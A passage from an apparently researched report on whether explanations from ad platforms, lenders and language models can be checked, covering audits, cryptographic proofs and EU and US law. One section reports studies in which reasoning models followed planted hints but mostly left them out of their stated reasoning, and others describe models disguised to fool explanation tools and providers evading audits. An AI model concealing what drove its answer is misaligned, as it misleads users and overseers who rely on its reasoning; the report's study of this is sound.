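Facebook has revised the button at least twice. In July 2019 it began to show more of the interests and categories that had matched a user with an ad, and to say more clearly where the information came from. Thulasi (2019), a Facebook product manager, wrote in *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* that the button had previously highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons". The 2018 experiments suggest that Facebook had been choosing the most common reasons instead.

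The second revision addressed Facebook's own role in choosing ads. The 2018 study had tested only whether Facebook reported the advertiser's choices. When many advertisers want to reach the same person, Facebook runs an auction and uses its own software to decide which ad she sees. According to *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), Meta added a summary of how a user's activity on and off its services "may inform" the machine-learning models that make this choice. Meta had extended the summary to Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels by April 2025.

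A statement that some activity "may inform" a model is nearly impossible to refute, but Meta might have had trouble making a stronger claim. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on the revision at Meta, describe the models' inputs as extremely complex and the connections the models make as nonintuitive.

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, examined the explanations after both changes. They recruited 201 Facebook users and collected 3,868 ads these users saw, with the targeting information Meta gave for each. Their most telling test used local ads, such as those for homes or events in a particular town, which advertisers presumably want people nearby to see. For 67% of the local ads, Meta listed only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. For another 17% it mentioned an interest, and for 16% it mentioned something the user had done, such as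 visiting the advertiser's website.

These explanations may still have been true. Meta now offers advertisers a tool, Advantage+, that uses AI to find an audience so they don't have to specify one. If a dentist asks only for adults in the United States and Meta's model picks people in the dentist's town, Meta reports the dentist's choice accurately but leaves out the model's choice, which is the one that mattered. Castleman and Korolova think this is the likely cause, but they could not see what the advertisers had asked for, and Meta doesn't reveal which ads use the tool. Their evidence therefore shows a serious omission, but not whether anything Meta wrote was false.

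If they are right, the method from 2018 is also much less useful now. A researcher who bought an ad through Advantage+ would know that she had asked for adults in the United States, but would know no more than anyone else about why Meta's model chose a particular person.

Castleman and Korolova also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Meta lets users ask to see fewer ads about a topic, and promises that they "won't get as many". The researchers randomly chose some participants to do this for either parenting or weight control. The share of parenting ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among people who asked to see fewer of them, but rose from 13.0% to 19.1% in the comparison group. The share of weight control ads rose in both groups, from 3.8% to 11.4% among people who asked to see fewer and from 2.9% to 16.1% in the comparison group.

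The researchers probably caused part of the increase themselves by sending participants who had seen no relevant ads to the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective. Their data don't justify that conclusion, because both differences were in the direction Meta promised, and with at most 22 ads per person the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

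### TikTok and the comments nobody wrote

Researchers can control what a user does on TikTok, though they can't choose the audience for its recommendations as an advertiser can on Facebook. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts, known as sockpuppets, to collect the reasons TikTok gave for recommending each video. Some accounts liked videos, some shared them, some followed other users and some did none of these things. The researchers then compared TikTok's reasons with what the accounts had done and with information about the videos.

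TikTok's explanations included the sentence "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. The researchers found many other reasons that did not fit the accounts' behaviour. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which could apply to millions of people.

This is a worse error than any in the Facebook study, because TikTok's reasons did not fit facts that users know about themselves. A bad method is a more likely cause than deception, since users could refute the false statements from memory and TikTok gained nothing obvious by inventing comments.

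TikTok's description of the feature suggests how the explanations might have gone wrong. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, the company wrote that it had tried to make the technical details easier to understand by breaking them down into reasons. One of these was "user interactions", which covered watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching. If the software registered only that some interaction had mattered and then picked a stock sentence to describe it, it could easily pick the wrong one. This is a guess that only TikTok could confirm.

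Results like these may not last long. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sockpuppet studies of TikTok's recommendations (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They did not retest the explanations. Changes to TikTok's website had broken the original software, and repeating the studies took about nine person-months of work. The results had changed too. An earlier study had found that following an account had the strongest influence on later recommendations, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video did. An explanation that listed a user's follows before her viewing habits might have been accurate at the time of the first study and inaccurate by the second.

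They also used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts, which showed that in some of the tests TikTok may not have considered the accounts' likes and follows at all. The website's follow button didn't seem to work even for ordinary users. An auditor who checks explanations against her own log of an account's activity could therefore accuse TikTok of ignoring a follow it had never registered. This problem doesn't arise with an account that has never commented, so the 34% is unusually solid evidence.

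### Has anyone caught a public relations attack?

None of these studies found a provider running a public relations attack. A researcher would have to show that the provider used a feature it was hiding and took its explanation from a surrogate built to leave that feature out. The Facebook experiments came closest to showing the first, since the researchers knew which attributes Facebook had left out. But Facebook picked its reason from the attributes the advertiser actually used, so there was no surrogate.

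This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the studies were not designed to find them. The TikTok researchers checked whether each reason fitted the account that received it. A public relations attack always passes this check, so this kind of test can only catch providers that give reasons that don't fit the account.

Lenders and employers are harder to study than social media, and outsiders learn much of what they know about their explanations from legal cases. The allegations about Earnest Operations' refusal letters suggested that the company used a bad method to produce its explanations, rather than a surrogate model. The iTutorGroup case did not depend on any reason the company had given.

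Fairwashing and disguised models are therefore known only from laboratory research. A bank that used either would look much like an honest bank in the tests run so far.

### Language models that explain their own answers

When a bank gives a false explanation, either somebody at the bank chose it or the bank's method is poor. Explanations from language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also be false because the model usually writes both the answer and the reason for it. The reason is generated text that doesn't have to describe the computation that led to the answer, so it can misstate the cause even if the provider is honest.

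Some newer models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which looks more like a record of how they reached it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours option C, or a piece of hidden data that contains the answer.
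3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, read its reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time, and the reasoning of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not a way to save space. Both models date from early 2025 and their makers have since released newer ones, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a user would find today.

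The two prompts in this test form an incoherent pair because they contain the same question but receive different answers. The hint is the discriminatory feature. This test goes further than a pair of loan decisions, because the tester also reads the model's stated reason. If the model switches from B to C because of the professor, but its explanation for C cites only the facts of the question, that explanation has the same form as one in a public relations attack. The provider may not have planned this, however, so the test can prove that the stated reason is incomplete, but not that anybody lied.

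The hint test also takes much less work than searching for incoherent pairs among loan applications. The tester inserts the hint herself, so she knows exactly which feature to examine, and an API will normally accept any question she sends. But the test covers only the influences she thought to insert, so a model's explanations might mention every hint and still leave out other influences.

Chance is a bigger problem here than with most lending models, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model chooses option C 5% of the time without a hint and 45% of the time with one. About one in nine of its C answers with the hint would probably have occurred anyway, and in those cases reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate. The Anthropic researchers adjusted their figures for this. An outside tester can do the same by repeating the question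 without the hint, if the API serves the same model each time.

The tester may not be able to read the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it showed users only a summary of their reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the tester can still prove that the hint changed the answer and that the user wasn't told, but she can't tell whether the model left the hint out of its reasoning or it was dropped from the summary.

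### How well people notice a misleading explanation

Most users will never run a hint test, and will judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured how well that judgment works. They showed 205 people in the United States and on an online work platform 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten answers were correct and thirty were wrong, and a language model wrote explanations defending both in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main source of that trust, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

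About 65% of the time, they said they relied on the explanation. In those cases they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and correct answers 4.59, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

The first comparison overstates how gullible people were. Participants who noticed a mistake because they knew the subject would tend to name their own knowledge as the source, which would remove them from the group that relied on the explanation. With the two groups combined, wrong answers average about 4.5 and correct ones about 4.9, so people could tell the difference, but only slightly.

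Participants' trust also depended on the question and on how the explanation was written. They rated their trust in wrong answers about one point lower for easy questions than for hard ones, which they knew less about. The most persuasive explanations for wrong answers read like expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. A provider that wanted people to believe a false reason would therefore do best to write an ordinary, dry letter like the ones banks already send.

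The experiment differs from a real service in two ways that could skew its results in opposite directions. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which might have made participants more suspicious than usual. But the researchers had removed the least convincing explanations, so participants saw only fairly polished ones.

Fan and colleagues also tested a different kind of deception from the bank's. Their explanations supported wrong answers, so a participant who knew some medicine or law had a chance of spotting the error. A refused applicant has no wrong answer to spot, because only the reason is false. If she knows that banks care about income, she will find a false reason about income easier to believe.

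## Can cryptographic proofs make a remote explanation trustworthy?

An applicant who can't recognise a false reason by reading it needs evidence that doesn't depend on her judgment. Le Merrer and Trédan ended their paper by calling for provable explanations, which would come with such evidence. A bank could supply it by handing over its model, but few would agree to. With cryptography, the bank can instead keep the model secret and prove that the model produced both the decision and the explanation.

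### Proving something about a secret model

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. One simple method is to append a long random number to the file of weights and publish a hash of the result. Nobody can work out the weights from the commitment (it is "hiding"), and the bank can't find different weights that match it (it is "binding").

The commitment alone doesn't connect the weights to any loan decision. To connect them, the bank needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The bank and the applicant agree on a public program P that takes a public input x and a secret input w, and returns 1 or 0. Here x contains the applicant's file, the commitment and the decision, and w contains the weights. P returns 1 if the weights match the commitment and a model with those weights gives that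 decision.

The bank then proves that it knows a w for which P(x, w) = 1. An honest bank can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest bank has only a negligible chance of getting a false proof accepted. The applicant learns nothing else about the weights.

A verifier can check the bank's proof far faster than she could rerun the computation. The bank writes each step as an equation and encodes all the intermediate numbers in polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the check uses a point chosen at random from 10⁷⁰, a bank that had altered one step would pass with a probability of at most one in 10⁶⁴. Extra random numbers mask the values that the bank has to reveal.

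All applicants must see the same commitment. Otherwise, a bank could use a different model for each applicant, so it should post the commitment somewhere public, such as a regulator's website.

### How ExpProof proves an explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these tools to LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a linear formula to the model's answers on altered copies of the applicant's file. Their system works as follows:

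1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. It publishes the model's architecture, and either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. The applicant sends her file and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and feeds the sum into a hash function, whose outputs determine how to alter the copies of her file. It proves that it made exactly these alterations.
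4. It runs the committed model on her real file and on every copy, and proves each answer.
5. If the settings call for it, the bank gives more weight to copies that resemble her file, and proves these weights with a table of exponentials.
6. It fits the linear formula, proves that the fit is close to the best possible, and sends her the largest coefficients with the decision and the proof.

The shared randomness prevents the bank from trying several random seeds and sending the most convenient result. The bank fixed its number before it saw the customer's, and she never learns the bank's, so neither can choose the samples. The bank could still claim that a request failed and ask her for a new number, so repeated failures should make her suspicious.

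In the last step, the bank avoids repeating the whole fitting procedure inside the proof. LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

$$\ell(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where X holds the n altered files, y holds the model's answers, and α penalises large coefficients. For this kind of problem, there is a second formula,

$$g(v)=-\frac{n}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2-v^{\top}y,$$

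whose value never exceeds the minimum of ℓ, provided that no entry of Xᵀv is larger than α in absolute value. The difference between ℓ(w) and g(v) is called the duality gap. Suppose the bank's coefficients give ℓ(w) = 0.1300 and it supplies a v with g(v) = 0.1295. No other coefficients can then do better than 0.1295, so the bank's fit is within 0.0005 of the best. Checking this takes a little arithmetic, however long the bank spent finding w and v.

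The permitted gap leaves the bank some room to change the explanation's coefficients. If the alterations have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the limit on the gap is 0.001, the bank can shift one coefficient by up to about 0.22. For an applicant exactly on the threshold, a feature that decided the outcome alone would have a coefficient of about 2. The bank could therefore swap the ranking of two features of similar importance but couldn't hide a dominant one.

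### Fidelity and cost

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the Adult income, Taiwanese credit-card and German Credit datasets. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, and their random forests had five or six trees. The proof software works with whole numbers, so they rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%.

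They measured fidelity as the share of 1,000 nearby points on which LIME's formula agreed with the model. They compared uniform with Gaussian alterations, each with and without the extra weight for similar copies. With 300 altered copies, the four versions performed similarly on neural networks, although Gaussian alterations did slightly better on the credit-card data. The researchers recommend Gaussian alterations without the weights as a good compromise between fidelity and the amount of computation.

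High fidelity can be meaningless for an applicant far from the threshold. If the model refuses every nearby file, a formula that always outputs "refuse" matches it perfectly but explains nothing. The researchers therefore also tried BorderLIME, which searches in several random directions for the nearest file with the opposite decision and runs LIME there. Its explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's but took about four times as long to prove.

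| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

The table shows the recommended version. Across all four versions of standard LIME, proofs for neural networks took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and were no larger than 13 KB. At 1.17 minutes per proof, a million explanations a year would require two or three servers running continuously. A bank could easily afford this for a model of that size, and an applicant could check her proof on an ordinary computer.

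### How a bank could mislead with a valid proof

ExpProof prevents the public relations attack, because the bank must explain the same committed model that made the decision. It also prevents a bank from using one model for auditors and another for customers, or from quietly replacing its model after an audit. Proofs of the decisions alone, without explanations, could provide these last two protections.

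The bank can still commit to a corrupted model. A model that recognises LIME's artificial inputs and treats them differently is one fixed function, so every proof about it would be valid. Yadav and colleagues concede that ExpProof can't prevent this. Their method of altering files may even make the artificial inputs easier to recognise, because it adds noise to every entry. An applicant's entry for citizenship might change from 1 to 1.13, a value that no real applicant has.

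One proposed remedy is a proof of training. The bank would prove that it obtained its weights by following a stated training procedure, which would expose any step that rewarded the model for harmless-looking explanations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents such proofs for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, so a proof for a bank's much smaller model should be manageable. But the bank also chooses the training data. If it added artificial files with labels based only on income, even an ordinary training procedure could teach the model to treat artificial files differently, so somebody would have to check the data too.

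A convenient choice of settings can hide a feature without any corruption. The bank that requires £25,000 from citizens and £45,000 from foreigners might record citizens as 0 and foreigners as 1, treat anything above 0.5 as foreign, and measure income in units of £20,000. The experiments with uniform alterations changed each entry by at most 0.2. If the foreigner on £30,000 applied, that setting would leave every copy of her file marked as foreign, with an income between £26,000 and £34,000. The model would refuse every copy, so LIME would assign no importance to either feature.

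BorderLIME might reveal the role of citizenship by moving to a file where the decision changes. But if the bank recorded foreigners as 10 instead of 1, with the dividing line at 5, the nearest such file would have an income of £45,000, and the explanation would mention only income. ExpProof makes the bank fix its settings in advance, but the bank can still run private trials before choosing them.

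The proof also doesn't establish that the input data are true. The applicant can see the file the bank used, because it is a public input to the proof, and she would notice a wrong income. She probably couldn't tell whether a credit score from an outside agency was correct. The bank could even hide her citizenship in an entry that is just as hard to check, by using a separate program to convert it into an "internal risk score" and giving the committed model only the score. ExpProof would cover only the steps after that score was computed.

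Yadav and colleagues present verifiable computation as necessary for people to fully trust explanations, but accept that explanations must also be faithful, stable and robust to attack.

### Proving fairness directly

An applicant who wants to know whether citizenship affected her refusal may not need an explanation, since the bank could prove the answer itself. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a certificate for this purpose. It gives a distance ε within which the sensitive features make no difference:

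$$\lVert x_{\text{other}}-x^*_{\text{other}}\rVert\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;C(x)=C(x^*).$$

Here x* is the applicant's file, and "other" means all the non-sensitive features. At the same bank, a foreigner earning £20,000 could receive a certificate for any distance below £5,000, because neither a citizen nor a foreigner with an income within that distance of hers would get the loan. The foreigner earning £30,000 could not receive any certificate, because a citizen with her income would have been approved.

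The networks in FairProof divide all possible files into regions with flat sides and compute a linear formula within each region. The bank's software starts in the applicant's region and repeatedly crosses the nearest side until it reaches a side where the decision changes. It repeats this search for every value of the sensitive features and reports the smallest distance to a changed decision. The bank then proves that it ran the search correctly.

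The definition requires comparing the decisions for different values of the sensitive features, but the algorithm printed in the main text never does this. For the foreigner on £30,000, it would find a distance of £15,000 as a foreigner and £5,000 as a citizen, and certify £5,000 even though the two decisions differ. A bank that used this method would also need to prove that the decisions match.

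With that addition, the certificate would be much harder to cheat than LIME because it covers every file within the stated distance, not just a sample. Making the model treat artificial files differently would not help someone cheat. But the certificate does not explain the refusal, so the applicant would still need an explanation to find out how to get the loan.

Proofs of this kind took an average of 1.17 minutes on the German Credit dataset and were 43.5 KB, but the networks had only two hidden layers of two to eight units. The preparation work grows exponentially with the number of units, and the researchers say the method may be impractical for very large models.

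Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, avoid that growth by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. Their system, PANDA, carries these bounds through the network and proves that even the worst case leaves the decision unchanged. For networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, it took under six minutes to prove that small changes to an image would not alter its classification. On one of FairProof's own small networks, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof. The tested code left out the zero-knowledge part, which they estimate would add only a small constant factor. Because PANDA's bounds are conservative, it can fail to certify a sound decision, so a missing certificate is not evidence of discrimination.

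Proofs about whole groups work on larger models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues point out that FairZK relies on aggregated statistics and gives weaker bounds than a proof about a particular person. A regulator might find such a proof useful, but an applicant could not use it to find out whether her own refusal depended on her citizenship.

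### Proofs for large language models

For the models behind chatbots, researchers have mostly worked on proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced a particular output. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with seven billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Solberg (*Sable*) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) by a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

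Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has handled a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token.

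Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such systems prove something other than the model customers use, and proposes checking random pieces of the provider's normal computation instead. This takes less work, but under the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that switch entire replies to a cheaper model. Lowering the share a provider could skip to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

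A proof of inference does not make a language model's explanation true. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint and left it out of its reasoning, a proof would have shown that Claude wrote that reasoning, but the reasoning would still have been incomplete. The provider could run LIME on a language model and prove the result, but that would mean proving hundreds of inferences. At Sable's speed for batches of four, proving the inferences for 300 altered prompts of 4,096 tokens each would take more than five hours.

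### Signed records and identity tests

Special hardware can provide evidence with much less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes remote attestation, in which some modern processors produce a signed report of which program they are running. Song objects that customers must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the hardware may be open to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. An attested program can also contain a corrupted model, just as a commitment can.

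An even simpler approach is to sign each API exchange. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a signed record that ties a request to its response, so that anyone can detect later changes or missing parts. Guan states that the record does not prove which weights the provider used, that there was no hidden prompt, or that the signer was honest. The record could still help customers who compare explanations, because a bank that signed two contradictory letters could not claim that a customer had forged one.

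Customers of language models can also test whether a service runs the model it advertises. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the served model tasks that it could complete with any of several equivalent tools, such as different email programs, and compares its choices of tool with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. In the experiments, the test told apart all 630 pairs of different models using 1,000 queries per service, which usually cost less than a dollar in total.

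Tests like this can give wrong results when the provider adds a hidden prompt to every request. In 15 tests on five unchanged models with such prompts, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model once, while an older test based on the models' wording did so ten times. A provider can also partly evade AgentProv by mixing models. In one experiment, a provider passed the test while using the real model for half of its answers and a cheaper one for the rest.

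The researchers also examined nine services run by other companies and found signs of hidden prompts in five. They compared each service's reported token count with their own count, rather than looking at its choice of tools. Three of the five had only about one extra token, which might only be a formatting difference, while the other two had seven and 25. A hidden prompt could contain an instruction not to mention certain reasons, but the prompt's contents can't be determined from a token count.

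AgentProv accepted seven of the nine services as running the advertised model, though nobody outside the companies knows which models the services were running. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and a bank's loan applicants don't have one.

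## Does the law let anyone check an explanation?

European and American laws give a loan applicant a right to reasons, but mostly leave checking those reasons to regulators and courts. A regulator or a court can sometimes demand a copy of the bank's model, but the applicant can't.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, it needs them for a contract or the person has agreed. She can then contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that information must contain.

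The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret and went to court. It had sent CK a score and told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. But this score showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

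CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation didn't fit the decision. A public relations attack always produces an explanation that fits, so its victim would have had no mismatch to cite.

A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to help determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. This resembles customers pooling their letters, except that the company would supply the records.

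The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR guaranteed CK enough information to check the explanation's accuracy. It warned that without such a guarantee, any company could give false information and the right to an explanation would be useless.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula alone isn't enough, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't justify withholding an explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

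The words "actually applied" make it unlawful to explain a surrogate as if it were the real model. The company must also make clear to her which of her personal data it used. If our bank truthfully told a foreigner only that £45,000 would have secured the loan, it would probably still break this rule by leaving out her citizenship.

But the Court did not give CK a way to check any of this. It answered the question about accuracy by restating the duty to explain, and added that a separate part of Article 15 lets her check her own data. She can therefore find out whether the company has her correct date of birth, but not whether the company gave it as much weight as it claims.

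### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled this out. A company that claims a trade secret must now show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

This procedure settles how much to disclose, and the Court did not require the authority or court to check that the explanation is true. It also begins only when a company claims secrecy. A bank that gives a false explanation has no reason to make that claim, since it is willing to disclose the surrogate.

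Data protection authorities can still investigate for themselves. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential. They can therefore verify an explanation, but an applicant depends on them to take up her case. CK's case took years. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the City Council of Vienna rejected her application to enforce the ruling, and she had to go to court again. The Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions more than five years after the first ruling.

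### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 doesn't cover every decision in which a person has the final say. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* helps fill this gap by letting people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to recital 171, as reproduced by Springlex, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

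It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It applies from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments adopted in July did not change that date. But the amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which, according to the National Law Review, include credit assessment.

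A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

The amended Article 111(2) also favours the bank. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, a bank could install a credit model in 2027, leave its design unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

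The Act also lets regulators inspect AI systems. National authorities can ask for a high-risk system's source code, but only to check it against requirements that don't yet apply to credit scoring, and only if other tests have proved insufficient. The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to provide access to its AI systems. These powers mainly cover systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. They wouldn't normally cover a bank's own scorecard.

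### Inspecting large platforms

The Digital Services Act comes closest to both requiring explanations and having them routinely checked. Online platforms must tell users the main parameters used to select them for an advertisement, so the law now covers explanations like those from Facebook's button. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to the relevant data and premises. The European Commission can carry out its own inspections and require a platform to explain its algorithms.

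An auditor with this access could find out why Meta's model chose a particular person when the advertiser had asked only for adults in the United States or, in this case, France, which outside researchers couldn't do. But the auditor assesses whether the platform meets its obligations overall, and a user can't require the auditor to rule on a single suspicious explanation.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

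Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons, and a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender considered. However, the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender whose model uses fifty features can therefore leave most of them out of its explanation.

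The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in two circulars how these rules applied to complex models. In the first, in 2022, it said that lenders could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation. In the second, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from the CFPB's sample form if it didn't describe the real one. The Massachusetts Attorney General later alleged that employees at Earnest Operations had picked reasons from a drop-down menu in much the same way.

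The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* describes the withdrawal of the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular. The CFPB said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the CFPB did not dispute the content or conclusions of any of the withdrawn documents.

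Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a statute or a regulation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. But they now have more room to argue about what counts as accurate when the reasons come from an approximate method such as LIME or SHAP.

American law also leaves most of the checking to people other than the applicant. Federal examiners can inspect the banks they supervise, and state attorneys general can investigate lenders, as in the Earnest case. Lenders generally have to keep records for 25 months, including applications and the reasons they gave for their decisions, so an examiner can compare the two. An applicant who sues may be able to obtain documents about the model, but she needs grounds to sue first, and a letter with false but plausible reasons doesn't give her any.

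### What an inspector should look at

Le Merrer and Trédan compare an inspection of the provider's own system to an inspection of a restaurant's kitchen. Customers see only what reaches the table, while the inspector can look at how the staff prepare it. At our bank, an inspection might go as follows:

1. Choose past refusal letters at random from the bank's records.
2. Run the bank's model on the same files and confirm that it gives the same decisions.
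3. Change only the citizenship in each file and run the model again.
4. Compare the rule stated in each letter with all the bank's other decisions.
5. Read the program that writes the letters.

The fourth step alone would show that the explanation "we refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" is false. In the earlier example, a fifth of all applicants were citizens who earned less than that and got the loan, so a bank with 100,000 applications on file would have about 20,000 counterexamples.

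The second step makes it hard for the bank to show the inspector a harmless substitute model, because a model that ignored citizenship could not reproduce the bank's decisions if the records contained an incoherent pair. The bank could falsify the records too, but they might then contradict letters that its customers had kept.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a general case for inspections of this kind. They distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only send queries, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations. They also describe outside-the-box access to material such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

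They argue that an auditor who can only send queries can't examine the parts of a system separately. For example, she can't tell an input filter from the model behind it. An auditor could recognise the disguised models built to fool LIME and SHAP, but only if she could see their components.

The documents may be even more useful than the weights for checking explanations. The allegations about Earnest concerned a menu and the employees who used it, and an expert could have studied the lending model without learning that either existed.

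### How much access is enough

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors gain from each of these resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, its number of queries and its size.

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. When the probe was large enough, more queries reduced its error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see.

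The second task was to detect when a provider answered a query with the model's output for a different input. The researchers chose the substitute to be as similar as possible to the real input while reversing the decision. Each probe's score was how often it would rank a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only the decisions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they used. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With full access, the probes scored about 0.69, which is far too low to support an accusation over a single answer.

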